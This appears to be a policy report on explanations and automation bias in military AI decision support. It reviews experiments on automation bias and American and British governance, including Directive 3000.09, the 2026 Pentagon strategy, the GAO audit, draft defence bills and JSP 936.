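If people cannot examine every recommendation, a confidence score might show them which ones to examine. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested this by labelling each recommendation "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which students learned meant 90% and 60%. Students used the labels, but the labels brought no overall benefit, with or without the fuller display. When a recommendation was labelled "somewhat" confident, students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

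An older experiment by McGuirl and Sarter found that confidence information reduced pilots' automation bias in decisions about ice on the wings. The results may differ because the low-confidence advice given to pilots was right only 25% of the time, while that given to the students was right 60% of the time. Always doing the opposite of low-confidence advice would have made the pilots right 75% of the time, but the students only 40%. A warning that advice is doubtful is most useful when the advice is more likely wrong than right, and a developer would probably fix a system like that before delivery.

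Letting operators choose when to open a fuller display explaining the advice, which might lead them to read it more carefully, did not improve accuracy in two experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues. Participants opened the display on about 41% of missions, mainly those they found difficult. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 participants never opened it and 12 always did. Raising the penalty for a mistake did not make people open it more often.

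Many military products have a "why?" button of this kind. It helps operators who already doubt the machine's advice, but operators with automation bias don't doubt it, so they have no reason to press the button.

### Wrong advice outside the military laboratory

Civilian experiments using quite different explanations have reached a similar conclusion. Bansal and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), gave people AI help in judging the tone of reviews and answering questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the people, so there was plenty of room for each to correct the other. People did better with the AI's help than without it, but explanations did not increase the gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

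*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, tended to show gains. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

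This agrees with the earlier calculation of team accuracy. Armed forces may still have reason to keep a person involved, such as to take legal responsibility or to refuse an unlawful order. But a ministry that keeps a person to improve accuracy should measure whether accuracy improves. The experiments in the meta-analysis also predate the strongest current models, which will more often be more accurate than the person.

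In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn studied automation bias in a military setting, though with civilians. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. How far people relied on the adviser also depended on the difficulty of the task and how the experimenters described the adviser's competence.

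A short course on AI could therefore leave soldiers in the worst position, impressed by the system without knowing enough to doubt it. This is plausible, but Horowitz and Kahn could not randomly assign people's level of AI knowledge, so those who knew more may also have differed in other ways, such as education or confidence.

### Who takes part in the experiments

Almost everyone in the vehicle experiments was a student. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed controlled experiments on transparency in work where mistakes endanger people. The review narrowed 1,714 search results to 17 experiments, about half of them military. The results generally favoured transparency, especially when people responded to proposals or supervised a system, and only two experiments found that it raised workload.

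Twelve of the 17 experiments used people with no expertise in the job, and one did not say who took part. The other four used specialists, who were nuclear plant operators, airline pilots and car drivers. None of the military experiments is known to have used military specialists.

The nuclear operators were licensed professionals working in a simulator of the type of control room used at their own plant. When the display showed more about what individual components were doing, they responded faster and noticed more problems. But when separate displays described the activity of software running the whole plant, they checked less for themselves and detected fewer deviations. This resembles what Loft's students did with the calculator, and suggests that experience does not protect people from the effect.

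Trials with serving officers have begun to fill the gap, but they have mostly not tested explanations. In the US Air Force's DASH trials of 2025, officers produced plans faster with AI tools, which fits the gains that Vaccaro and colleagues found in creative tasks. But the trials mainly compared planning with and without AI, so they provide little evidence about explanations. It is still largely unknown whether experienced officers reject more bad advice after reading the reasons for it.

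Explainable AI researchers rarely test their explanations on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, identified 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 mentioned some kind of evaluation with people in the title or abstract. The researchers read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation on people.

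The figure is almost certainly too low. The search included phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", the term many researchers use. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, found 100 articles with user studies in that one area of computing. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, about one in five of which had tested explanations with users. Even by that count, most methods reach defence buyers without evidence that they help anyone.

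The quality of the tests is also a problem. Some of the 128 papers only asked people whether they found the output explainable, or compared the new method with an obviously bad explanation. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. A ministry that requires "explainable AI" in a contract could receive a product that meets the wording but that no operator has ever tried.

### What each role needs

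An explanation that suits one member of a military staff may be useless to another. Researchers have rarely compared roles directly, so the discussion below is based partly on what each job involves.

Sensor operators have the least time. Bung Tidblom and Jansson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Situation Awareness for AEW&C Operators*, studied the crews of Saab's airborne radar aircraft, which watch large areas of air and sea. The radar produces separate dots, and software links those that seem to come from the same object into a track with an estimated speed and course. Waves and birds can also produce dots, so a surveillance operator needs to know whether a track is real before asking what it is. A display could show which dots the software has linked, how recent they are and why it flagged the track as unusual. The operator could then check the radar data directly, which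 is better than reading a paragraph of reasons.

A fighter controller on the same aircraft guides jets towards their objectives and keeps them safe. The controller depends more on forecasts, such as where a hostile formation will be in two minutes and how far off that estimate could be. Bung Tidblom and Jansson considered a formation-recognition tool one of their most promising ideas. An error about which aircraft are flying together could send a pilot towards four aircraft instead of two.

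Intelligence analysts usually have more time, and they mainly need to know where the information came from. Australia's defence science agency has funded research on explanations for analysts who deal with complex situations at sea. According to the University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions*, knowing the reasons for a decision helps these analysts judge both the decision and the information behind it. If software reports that three sources place a missile launcher in a village, an analyst needs to know whether two of them copied the third. Neither a heatmap nor a confidence score that treats the sources as independent can show this.

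Commanders mostly choose between plans. In an earlier project for the same agency, the University of Melbourne developed ways to explain an AI planner's decisions to military commanders. In experiments, people allocated resources better with these explanations than without any. Counterfactual explanations suit choices between plans, provided they come with each plan's assumptions about the enemy and the conditions under which it would fail. Commanders also often hear the advice from a staff officer who has shortened it, so a display that shows uncertainty well is of little use if the briefing leaves the uncertainty out.

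Legal advisers need facts that a score tends to hide. Under the law of war, an attacker has to take feasible steps to verify that a target is military, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A threat score is not enough to settle either point, even with a breakdown of the features behind it. The adviser would want to know what the target is being used for, when someone last looked at it, how the software estimated the number of civilians and what evidence counted against the system's assessment. The most important fact may be missing from the system, such as a school that opened after the map was last updated. No explanation of the output will reveal it, so the adviser also needs a list of the data the system used and enough time to ask someone who knows the area.

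## The United States: from responsible AI plans to the 2026 strategy

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, while DARPA's explainable AI programme was still running. Four of them require staff to use judgement and remain responsible for AI ("responsible"), try to reduce unintended bias ("equitable"), test each system for well-defined uses ("reliable") and be able to switch off a system that misbehaves ("governable").

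The other principle, "traceable", comes closest to requiring explanations. The department restates it in its directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Relevant personnel must have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, how it was developed and how to operate it. The principle also calls for "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation".

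A developer could meet this standard with thorough documentation of the training data and a good course for operators, even if the system did not explain individual outputs. The principle also does not mention logs of what a system recommended, when, and who accepted it. After a wrong decision at the camp, an investigator could find out which images the developers had used for training, but not necessarily which scores the officer had seen. The words "relevant" and "appropriate" also let the department decide who must understand a system, and how well. That discretion is reasonable for rules that cover both spare-parts forecasts and targeting, but it gives an auditor little to test against.

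### The 2022 Pathway

The department turned the principles into a work plan in two steps. In May 2021 the deputy defence secretary named six priority areas, or tenets, including governance, "warfighter trust" and the AI workforce. In June 2022 the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway divided them into 64 lines of effort and assigned each to an office. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes guidance, while the armed services and defence agencies carry it out and find the staff.

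According to the Pathway, responsible AI overcomes "uncertainty and hesitancy" and so speeds adoption. This goal differs from calibrated trust, because soldiers ought to hesitate over a system that is often wrong. Most of the measures under the trust tenet were more careful than this goal. They included training, testing, live monitoring and user feedback, all of which could expose a bad system. The tenet also called for measures of an algorithm's confidence, but this idea later proved weaker, as confidence labels brought no overall benefit in the University of Western Australia's experiment.

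### What Directive 3000.09 requires of software that advises

The department issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Designers of both must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ..." and must make displays readily understandable to trained operators. Depending on how much harm an unintended attack could do, designers must also use technologies and data sources that are "explainable by relevant personnel". An engineer who can explain the system to an inspector might satisfy that rule even if the operator never receives an explanation.

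Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision lengthened the document from 15 pages to 24 and added the ethical principles, a flowchart for programme managers and a working group, but set no major new limits on autonomous weapons.

Whether the directive applies to software that only advises depends on where the software runs. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that point out possible targets to an operator or rank them. Its rules on judgement, testing and displays would apply to the camp's threat-scoring software if the software were part of a gun turret. They probably would not apply if the officer read the same scores on a laptop and radioed a gun crew, because the directive covers weapon systems and a laptop is not one. The law of war and the ethical principles would still apply, but they do not require the directive's specific checks.

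*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes closing this gap by treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The rules would then cover the software that now does much of the deciding. The definition would need a limit, though, since a weather forecast also influences when a pilot strikes. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that, giving the department an opportunity to settle the matter. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without a new public version.

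### The strategy of 9 January 2026

By then the department had changed its priorities. On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, issued its strategy as a six-page memorandum from the secretary to senior officials and commanders. The secretary orders them to build an "AI-first" force, on the view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it.

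The memorandum names seven projects meant to set the pace. Agent Network, the most important of them for decision support, will develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". AI agents are software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it, so the project covers both a staff's draft plan and the last steps before an attack. The memorandum does not specify which of those steps require a human decision. Another project, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million military and civilian personnel access to leading commercial models.

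Under the strategy, officials must eliminate "blockers", including obstacles in data sharing, security approvals, contracting, hiring, and testing and certification. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any non-statutory requirement. The memorandum does not name Directive 3000.09 or the Pathway as targets, but its wording would allow the board to waive parts of both, because they are department policy. Congress had already taken an interest in such exceptions. LawAI, a legal research group, lists a policy on autonomous weapons waivers and a framework for assessing AI models among the notable AI provisions of the fiscal 2026 defence act.

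The department also wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. Officers would get better models sooner but would have to keep relearning where their software fails. The National Academies had warned that a mental model formed in training can be out of date by the time of the mission, and changing the software monthly would create this problem for nearly everyone who uses it.

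The department will judge its projects by how fast it deploys them, how much people use them and how they affect missions. Future funding will depend mainly on usage and mission effects. Measuring usage could reward automation bias, because an officer who accepts every recommendation would score highly. Measuring mission effects could correct this if evaluators also count the wrong recommendations that people accepted, but the memorandum does not specify that.

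### A new meaning for "responsible AI"

The passage on responsible AI has the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It forbids models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and orders benchmarks for model objectivity within 90 days. It also requires models to be free of usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. Within 180 days (by 8 July 2026), every contract for AI services was to include the words "any lawful use".

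The earlier policy mostly placed duties on the department, such as training its staff and documenting its systems, whereas the new passage mostly places conditions on the department's suppliers. An officer needs truthful answers from a decision support system, but a model can meet both conditions without its operator knowing why it ranked one truck above another. The memorandum contains nothing about explanations or human judgement. It neither mentions nor repeals the 2020 principles, but it orders the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy into line with the new strategy.

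The demand for unrestricted use led to an open dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that Anthropic refused because it was concerned that the military could use its products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. The department held that a supplier's policy should not restrict lawful operations. In February the government accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. On 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism and had no articulable basis for believing that it would sabotage its model. The government was likely to contest the ruling, and a narrower case was still before an appeals court. Popular AI (2026) notes in *The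 Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that the department remains free to choose another supplier.

Both sides had reasonable concerns about control. A commander who plans an operation around a model can't have the supplier withdraw it halfway through. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the June presidential memorandum bars suppliers from disabling models already in use. But "any lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does, and American law contained few rules written for AI that advises on the use of force.

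### The audit of October 2026

GAO published its audit on 14 October 2026. In April, nearly four years after the Pathway, 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort were still incomplete. One of the first the department finished was to appoint responsible AI leads in its various parts, who were supposed to support the rest of the work.

*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that GAO found the central office had filled only three of its ten authorised positions in February 2026. The department reported 378 uses of AI that month. The armed services have their own staff, but these figures suggest that the central office could check little of this use itself.

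Coordination had also lapsed. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) recounts GAO's finding that the Responsible AI Working Council, the department's permanent forum on the subject since 2021, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they had during the gap. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating work from the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn from others' practices while building its own governance system. The council now meets again but still has no charter setting out its members' responsibilities.

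GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one use of AI each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that in four cases respondents said no requirements matched the responsible AI tenets. In three cases they did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. GAO selected the cases, so the results do not show how common these problems are across all 378. The doubt about monitoring is still worrying because users would rely on it to notice a fall in accuracy like the one Shaya found when a network had to recognise vehicles in new scenes.

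The audit recommended that the CDAO define the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule, and that it address the shortage of staff. The department agreed with both recommendations, but its response to an earlier audit suggests that this may not lead to much. GAO had recommended a timeline for defining and identifying the AI workforce. The department partially agreed and produced a plan, which it said needed more money, but the recommendation was still open in September 2025. In its new report, GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out the earlier recommendations on AI.

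The CDAO's new reporting line may matter as much as the vacancies. Until August 2025 the office, which oversees responsible AI, reported to the deputy secretary, the department's second most senior official. It now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also runs the Barrier Removal Board under the January strategy and whose job therefore includes removing obstacles to adoption.

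GAO mainly examined whether the department had done the work it had assigned itself. Its findings do not show whether operators understand their systems, and completing all 64 efforts would not prove that they do.

### Congress and the fiscal 2027 defence bill

Congress sets much of the department's policy in an annual defence authorisation act. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027 on 10 June 2026, and the Senate provisions described here come from that draft. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, traces most of them to a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The draft would write the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and give it more content. Systems would have to

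- let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control if something fails
- give the people in charge enough data to monitor them
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and department policy.

The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could help settle arguments that now rest on student experiments by showing how often operators in service notice a machine's mistakes. The rule on records goes further than the "traceable" principle because it concerns the selection of particular targets. The "logic" of a neural network is harder to record than the data, because the network's weights do not show why it produced a given output.

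The committee adopted an amendment from Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, who contributed the idea of "ultimate human responsibility". Under the amendment, the design and use of a system must enable commanders and operators to exercise that responsibility over the use of force. The bill behind it, the Office of Sen. Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), applies this rule to "any autonomous weapon system or artificial intelligence capability" that the department develops, buys or operates. This scope is much broader than that of Directive 3000.09 and would probably include the laptop at the camp. The bill defines the use of force as military force against a target, so the rule would be less relevant to logistics software. Kelly nevertheless voted against the whole defence bill, which the committee approved by 18 votes to 9, according to Small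 Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026).

A law can make an officer responsible for a strike without giving the officer any means of understanding or checking it. The Senate draft reduces that danger by requiring monitoring data and ways to intervene, but it does not set a minimum time for a decision or require anyone to test whether operators catch errors.

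Two other limits in the draft drew more attention. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill would ban using AI to launch nuclear weapons or to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Liang adds that the bill leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI choosing targets for nuclear weapons, and that it would protect people from domestic surveillance less specifically than rival Democratic bills.

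The House of Representatives addressed advisory software more directly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a provision in a House subcommittee's draft that would require guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. The provision lists operational planning, target development, the choice of weapons for a target, and recommendations to attack. The House Armed Services Committee also included a framework for rapidly deploying new AI models in the same draft. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July.

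On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text based on the two chambers' bills. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the chambers still disagreed on some points. It is unconfirmed whether the provisions on human responsibility and advisory AI survived. The negotiated bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has no section under either heading in its research and testing title, but the House committee had placed its provision in a different title. The June wording is therefore evidence of what the committees wanted, but it is not law.

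### Speed and stricter rules

The first argument for adopting military AI quickly is competition with rival states. GAO itself accepts that they are investing heavily in it, and a staff that needs a day to make a plan may lose to one that needs an hour. Officers in the DASH trials did plan faster with AI tools. Delay also harms people, such as soldiers who die because slow approval kept a better sensor or planning tool from them. Supporters of stricter rules largely accept the case for speed. The *AI Guardrails Act* (Office of Sen. Elissa Slotkin, 2026) would put limits on military AI into law, but its one-page summary begins by calling for the department to adopt AI "at speed and at scale".

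Getting better models sooner can also improve decisions more than adding an explanation would. In the earlier illustration, the advice was right 90% of the time, the person corrected half of the errors, and the team was right in about 93% of cases. If a new model gave advice that was right 95% of the time, the team would be right in about 96% of cases. An explanation that helped the person correct 70% of the old model's errors would raise the team's accuracy only to about 95%, and the experiments so far give little reason to expect that much improvement. Someone who prioritises speed could therefore reasonably argue that the department should not wait for explanations.

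The January strategy calls for feedback from the field within days because it may reveal faults that a laboratory would miss. There is also little reason to keep the older approach. Whatever its principles, it protected few people because 29 of the plan's efforts were unfinished and its council had stopped meeting.

The argument for stricter rules is that if operators under time pressure miss many of a machine's errors, someone has to find those errors before the operators receive the system. A commercial model used by three million people can also repeat the same mistake in many headquarters at once, while a poor human adviser misleads only one. Competition with a rival doesn't make such mistakes less harmful, and an update can't reverse some of them, such as a strike on a school.

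Rules in a statute would also last longer than a policy. The January memorandum changed the official meaning of responsible AI in one paragraph, and its board can waive requirements that Congress has not written into law. Clear rules would benefit the department too. In a statement on the new bill, the Office of Sen. Chris Coons (2026) warned that punishing companies for refusing illegal demands would discourage them from working with the government. It presented the bill's safeguards as a way to prevent deadly accidents while still using the technology.

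Some critics think even the proposed laws are too weak. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) compares the Senate proposals and finds important gaps in the protection of civilians. The wording of the Senate draft gives this criticism some support, because a ban on lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves the department to decide what is appropriate, as it has since 2012.

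The most useful disagreement between the two camps is about testing. The calculation in favour of speed works only if a new model is right 95% of the time where officers use it. If its accuracy fell to 60% in an unfamiliar theatre, the same team would be right in about 79% of cases, and nobody would know until the mistakes became visible. Fast adoption therefore needs realistic tests more than slow adoption does, yet the January strategy lists testing among the areas likely to contain blockers. The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that these systems work against an enemy who adapts, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

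## The United Kingdom: from teaming concept to binding rules

Britain's rules for military AI also rely heavily on testing, although they grew out of an idea about human-machine teams. In May 2018 the Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming (JCN 1/18)* examined how robots and AI might change conflict and how the armed forces could gain an advantage by combining them with people. As a concept note, it explored possible futures and did not bind anyone who built or bought software.

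The note also signalled a more flexible definition of autonomous weapons. According to *Shifting definitions* (2018), by the campaign group Article 36, the ministry had previously reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". No machine of the time understood a commander's intent, so hardly any weapon could count as autonomous under that definition, however much it did without an operator. Article 36 welcomed the change and thought pressure from campaigners and members of parliament had probably caused it.

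By 2022 the Ministry of Defence was more concerned with whether people understood the machines. Its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) described teaming as combining human inventiveness and responsibility with the speed of machine analysis. A companion policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), set five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The "understanding" principle says that AI systems and their outputs "must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals", and it requires developers to design the means of understanding into the system. This goes further than the American "traceable" principle, which does not cover individual outputs. The words "appropriately" and "relevant" leave the ministry as much discretion as similar words left the Pentagon.

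The ministry also expected new technology to shorten decision times dramatically and "tax the limits of human understanding", which would make the principle hard to follow. One of its early successes was a trial in May 2021, when soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade used machine-learning software to process data on terrain and surroundings for planning. The ministry said the software saved a lot of planning time and produced results at least as good as the human team's. The published account gives no figures and does not cover whether the soldiers understood the results or found mistakes in them.

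In May 2024, researchers supporting a ministry project on future command and control warned that even people with access to a system's source code might be unable to predict its behaviour, especially once it interacted with other AI systems. They also thought it was unclear who would take responsibility for a model's errors. Six months later, the ministry issued rules intended to make that responsibility clear.

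### Approval and accountability under JSP 936

The Ministry of Defence's binding rules on AI are in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936. A Joint Service Publication (JSP) is internal policy that the ministry's staff and the armed forces must follow, but it is not law. JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended practice. The rules cover, for example, software that recognises objects in surveillance footage and tools that develop courses of action, which are proposed plans for carrying out a commander's intent. They exclude common office software if the risk from its output is low.

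Teams have some room to depart even from the compulsory steps. In a cover note, the ministry said the rules were in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. A team that cannot meet a requirement must assess and manage the additional risk.

Suppose the Army wants a planning aid for a brigade headquarters. The software would use maps, fuel reports and intelligence to recommend where to put supply depots and which roads convoys should use, and staff officers would make the decisions.

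At the start, the project team must get legal advice and identify everyone the software could affect, from convoy drivers to civilians who live along the roads. It must also assess the ethical risk, because the rating determines who can approve the project. The Army can approve a minor or moderate risk itself. A major risk needs approval at Ministry of Defence level, for instance from the ministry's investment committee. Severe and critical risks go to the second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. The planning aid might count as a moderate risk. If the Army later wanted the same software to rank enemy targets, the team would have to repeat the assessment, and the ministry gives special attention to AI that contributes to attacks.

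The rating can understate the remaining risk because it assumes that every safeguard works as intended, and one of those safeguards is usually a person. Suppose the planning aid would choose an unsafe road in 10 of every 100 plans. If the team assumes that staff officers will catch eight of those, two dangerous plans remain. If automation bias means that they catch only five, five remain, and the true risk is two and a half times the approved risk. JSP 936 requires teams to involve users in testing, which could expose the problem, but it does not explicitly require anyone to measure how often users catch errors.

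Each major part of defence, such as the Army, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure that it has suitable checks and people in place. The organisation's board must also send the second permanent under-secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. The senior officer does not test or certify individual systems, so the project's leader and engineers would do most of the work for the planning aid. Large projects should also have an ethics manager and an independent check.

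The Ministry of Defence holds that responsibility for an AI system's behaviour extends beyond the operator. For every agreed use of the planning aid, the project team must state where people exercise control and who is ultimately accountable. It must also analyse how people and software divide the work, to make sure that there is "no accountability gap". If a convoy drove into a minefield because the software had an old map, an investigator could look beyond the captain who accepted the route to the named person responsible for the map data. When the team hands the software over to another organisation, the senior officer there must understand and accept the risk of using it.

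### What the rules require on explanation, training and records

In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence accepts that it can be "difficult or impossible" to explain in human terms how a machine-learning system reached an individual decision. It says that what matters "is the effectiveness and performance of these systems", and therefore calls testing critically important.

The rules on explanation contain fairly few compulsory steps. The team must identify each group that deals with the planning aid and work out how much that group needs to understand. It "should", but does not have to, provide explanations suited to each group and measures of uncertainty that users can follow. A team could therefore meet the compulsory steps with good training and test results, even if the planning aid never gave a reason for choosing a road.

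That is a defensible position, since experiments so far have rarely found that explanations help people reject wrong advice. Testing is also the better way to find faults before soldiers depend on the software. But a test result describes average performance. If the planning aid chooses a safe road 95% of the time and recommends 40 roads in a week, the brigade should expect two unsafe ones without knowing which they are. An explanation might help an officer find them, for instance by showing that the software had treated a damaged bridge as intact.

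For software that advises an operator, the ministry also recommends identifying alternative sources of information and where they came from. This may be more useful than the software's own explanation, which may repeat its mistake. An engineer's report on the bridge, for example, is independent of the planning aid. The ministry also recommends that a subject expert check the output when AI supports an important or risky decision, but neither step is compulsory.

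The rules on testing are stricter. Engineers must test the planning aid across the full range of conditions it is meant for, including unusual ones, and show that it behaves safely outside them. They must keep separate data for training, for their own tests and for an independent check. The data for the independent check should, where possible, be collected separately, which could reveal a fault like the reliance on background that Shaya found. But if all the data came from the same training area, the planning aid could pass and still fail abroad.

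The Ministry of Defence says training should help users calibrate their trust in a system. It should also cover unusual situations that strain both the people and the software and force them to fall back on other ways of working. The brigade could, for example, run an exercise in which the software recommends a flooded road and then stops working, so that staff have to notice the error and finish the plan by hand. Staff would then be practising the skill that better displays mostly failed to improve in the Australian experiments. When the ministry issued the rules, however, it had not yet defined the skills required for any AI-specific role.

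The records that JSP 936 requires would let an investigator reconstruct much of the planning aid's history. Developers must record where the data came from, control changes to it, and provide information on each model's known errors and weaknesses. Senior leaders must keep evidence for their decisions about ethical risk. Any document that staff produce with the planning aid must state that they used AI. But JSP 936, like the American principle, does not explicitly require a log of each recommendation and what the officer did with it.

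Members of the ministry's ethics advisory panel discussed a similar problem in December 2025 (Ministry of Defence, *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes*, 2025). They suggested that future doctrine could cover how to track several AI systems that each inform many small actions, and how people have checked them. They also warned that software used well before a targeting decision can have an "invisible" influence on it. For example, if the planning aid puts the fuel depot in the north, the brigade may later attack there, although nobody asked the software for a target.

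### From policy to practice

The Ministry of Defence described its implementation of responsible AI as "at a formative stage" in *Laying the Groundwork*, its October 2025 account of progress. Seventeen organisations had appointed senior officers, and more than half of the ministry's organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Every senior officer's statement mentioned a shortage of qualified people, which the ministry called its most significant challenge.

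The British account is less useful as evidence than the American audit because it summarises statements by the organisations that own the systems, whereas GAO is independent of the Pentagon. The British account does not give the number of systems, their risk ratings or the number of projects stopped. The Ministry of Defence concluded from the statements that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity, but readers outside the ministry cannot check that conclusion.

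They also cannot check how a team arrives at a risk rating. *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies a set of AI ethics cards made with the ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, states that the second part of JSP 936, which includes a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not available to the general public. Suppliers have more guidance. Burges Salmon, a law firm, reports that the Defence AI Centre has published a handbook indicating how the ministry expects developers to design AI and provide evidence that it works.

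The ethics panel, whose members include Richard Moyes of Article 36, provides some outside challenge. At the December meeting, its first since February, members wanted the ministry to create ways for people to disagree with a machine. Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told them that wrong advice causes harm only if somebody accepts and acts on it. Safeguards should therefore focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output. This standard is more demanding than requiring users to understand the system, because a captain may understand the planning aid and still have no time to propose another road.

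Research on explanation has continued alongside the policy. A joint programme of Dstl and a research council led to a two-year, £1.25 million project on explainable support for intelligence analysts. British and American defence scientists also helped write *Give us a hand, mate!*, a review of research on human-machine teaming. Planned spending on equipment is much larger. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, put it at more than $6.6 billion for autonomous systems by 2030.

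In June 2026 John Healey, the defence secretary, and senior officials called for much faster adoption of AI in a letter to all Ministry of Defence staff, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). They announced a taskforce whose four areas of work include automated planning, so the imaginary planning aid would now be a priority. They also wanted a "cultural shift to move away from scepticism", much as the Pentagon's 2022 Pathway had aimed to overcome hesitancy.

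The same letter promised a new strategic approach to AI and further work on the ministry's legal and ethical framework. JSP 936 requires a review at least every two years, so one was due by November 2026. The November 2024 version still appears to be the latest public one.

### Criticism and the ministry's answers

Parliament has pressed the Ministry of Defence both to be careful and to move faster. The *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* acknowledged "significant challenges in a high-impact Defence context" but maintained that the armed forces had to embrace AI to keep their technological edge. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* focused more on whether the ministry could use AI at all. According to the consultancy Guidehouse, the committee noted that the ministry had missed several targets in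 its digital strategy, and it expected cultural change to take longer than planned.

Independent critics mostly want stronger safeguards. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) argues that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards raise concerns about human control. Cole and Wilkinson call for mandatory testing and more transparency about how the ministry deploys AI. JSP 936 already makes testing compulsory, but the organisation that wants a system can also arrange its tests and approve its risk, and no statute stops the ministry from changing the rules.

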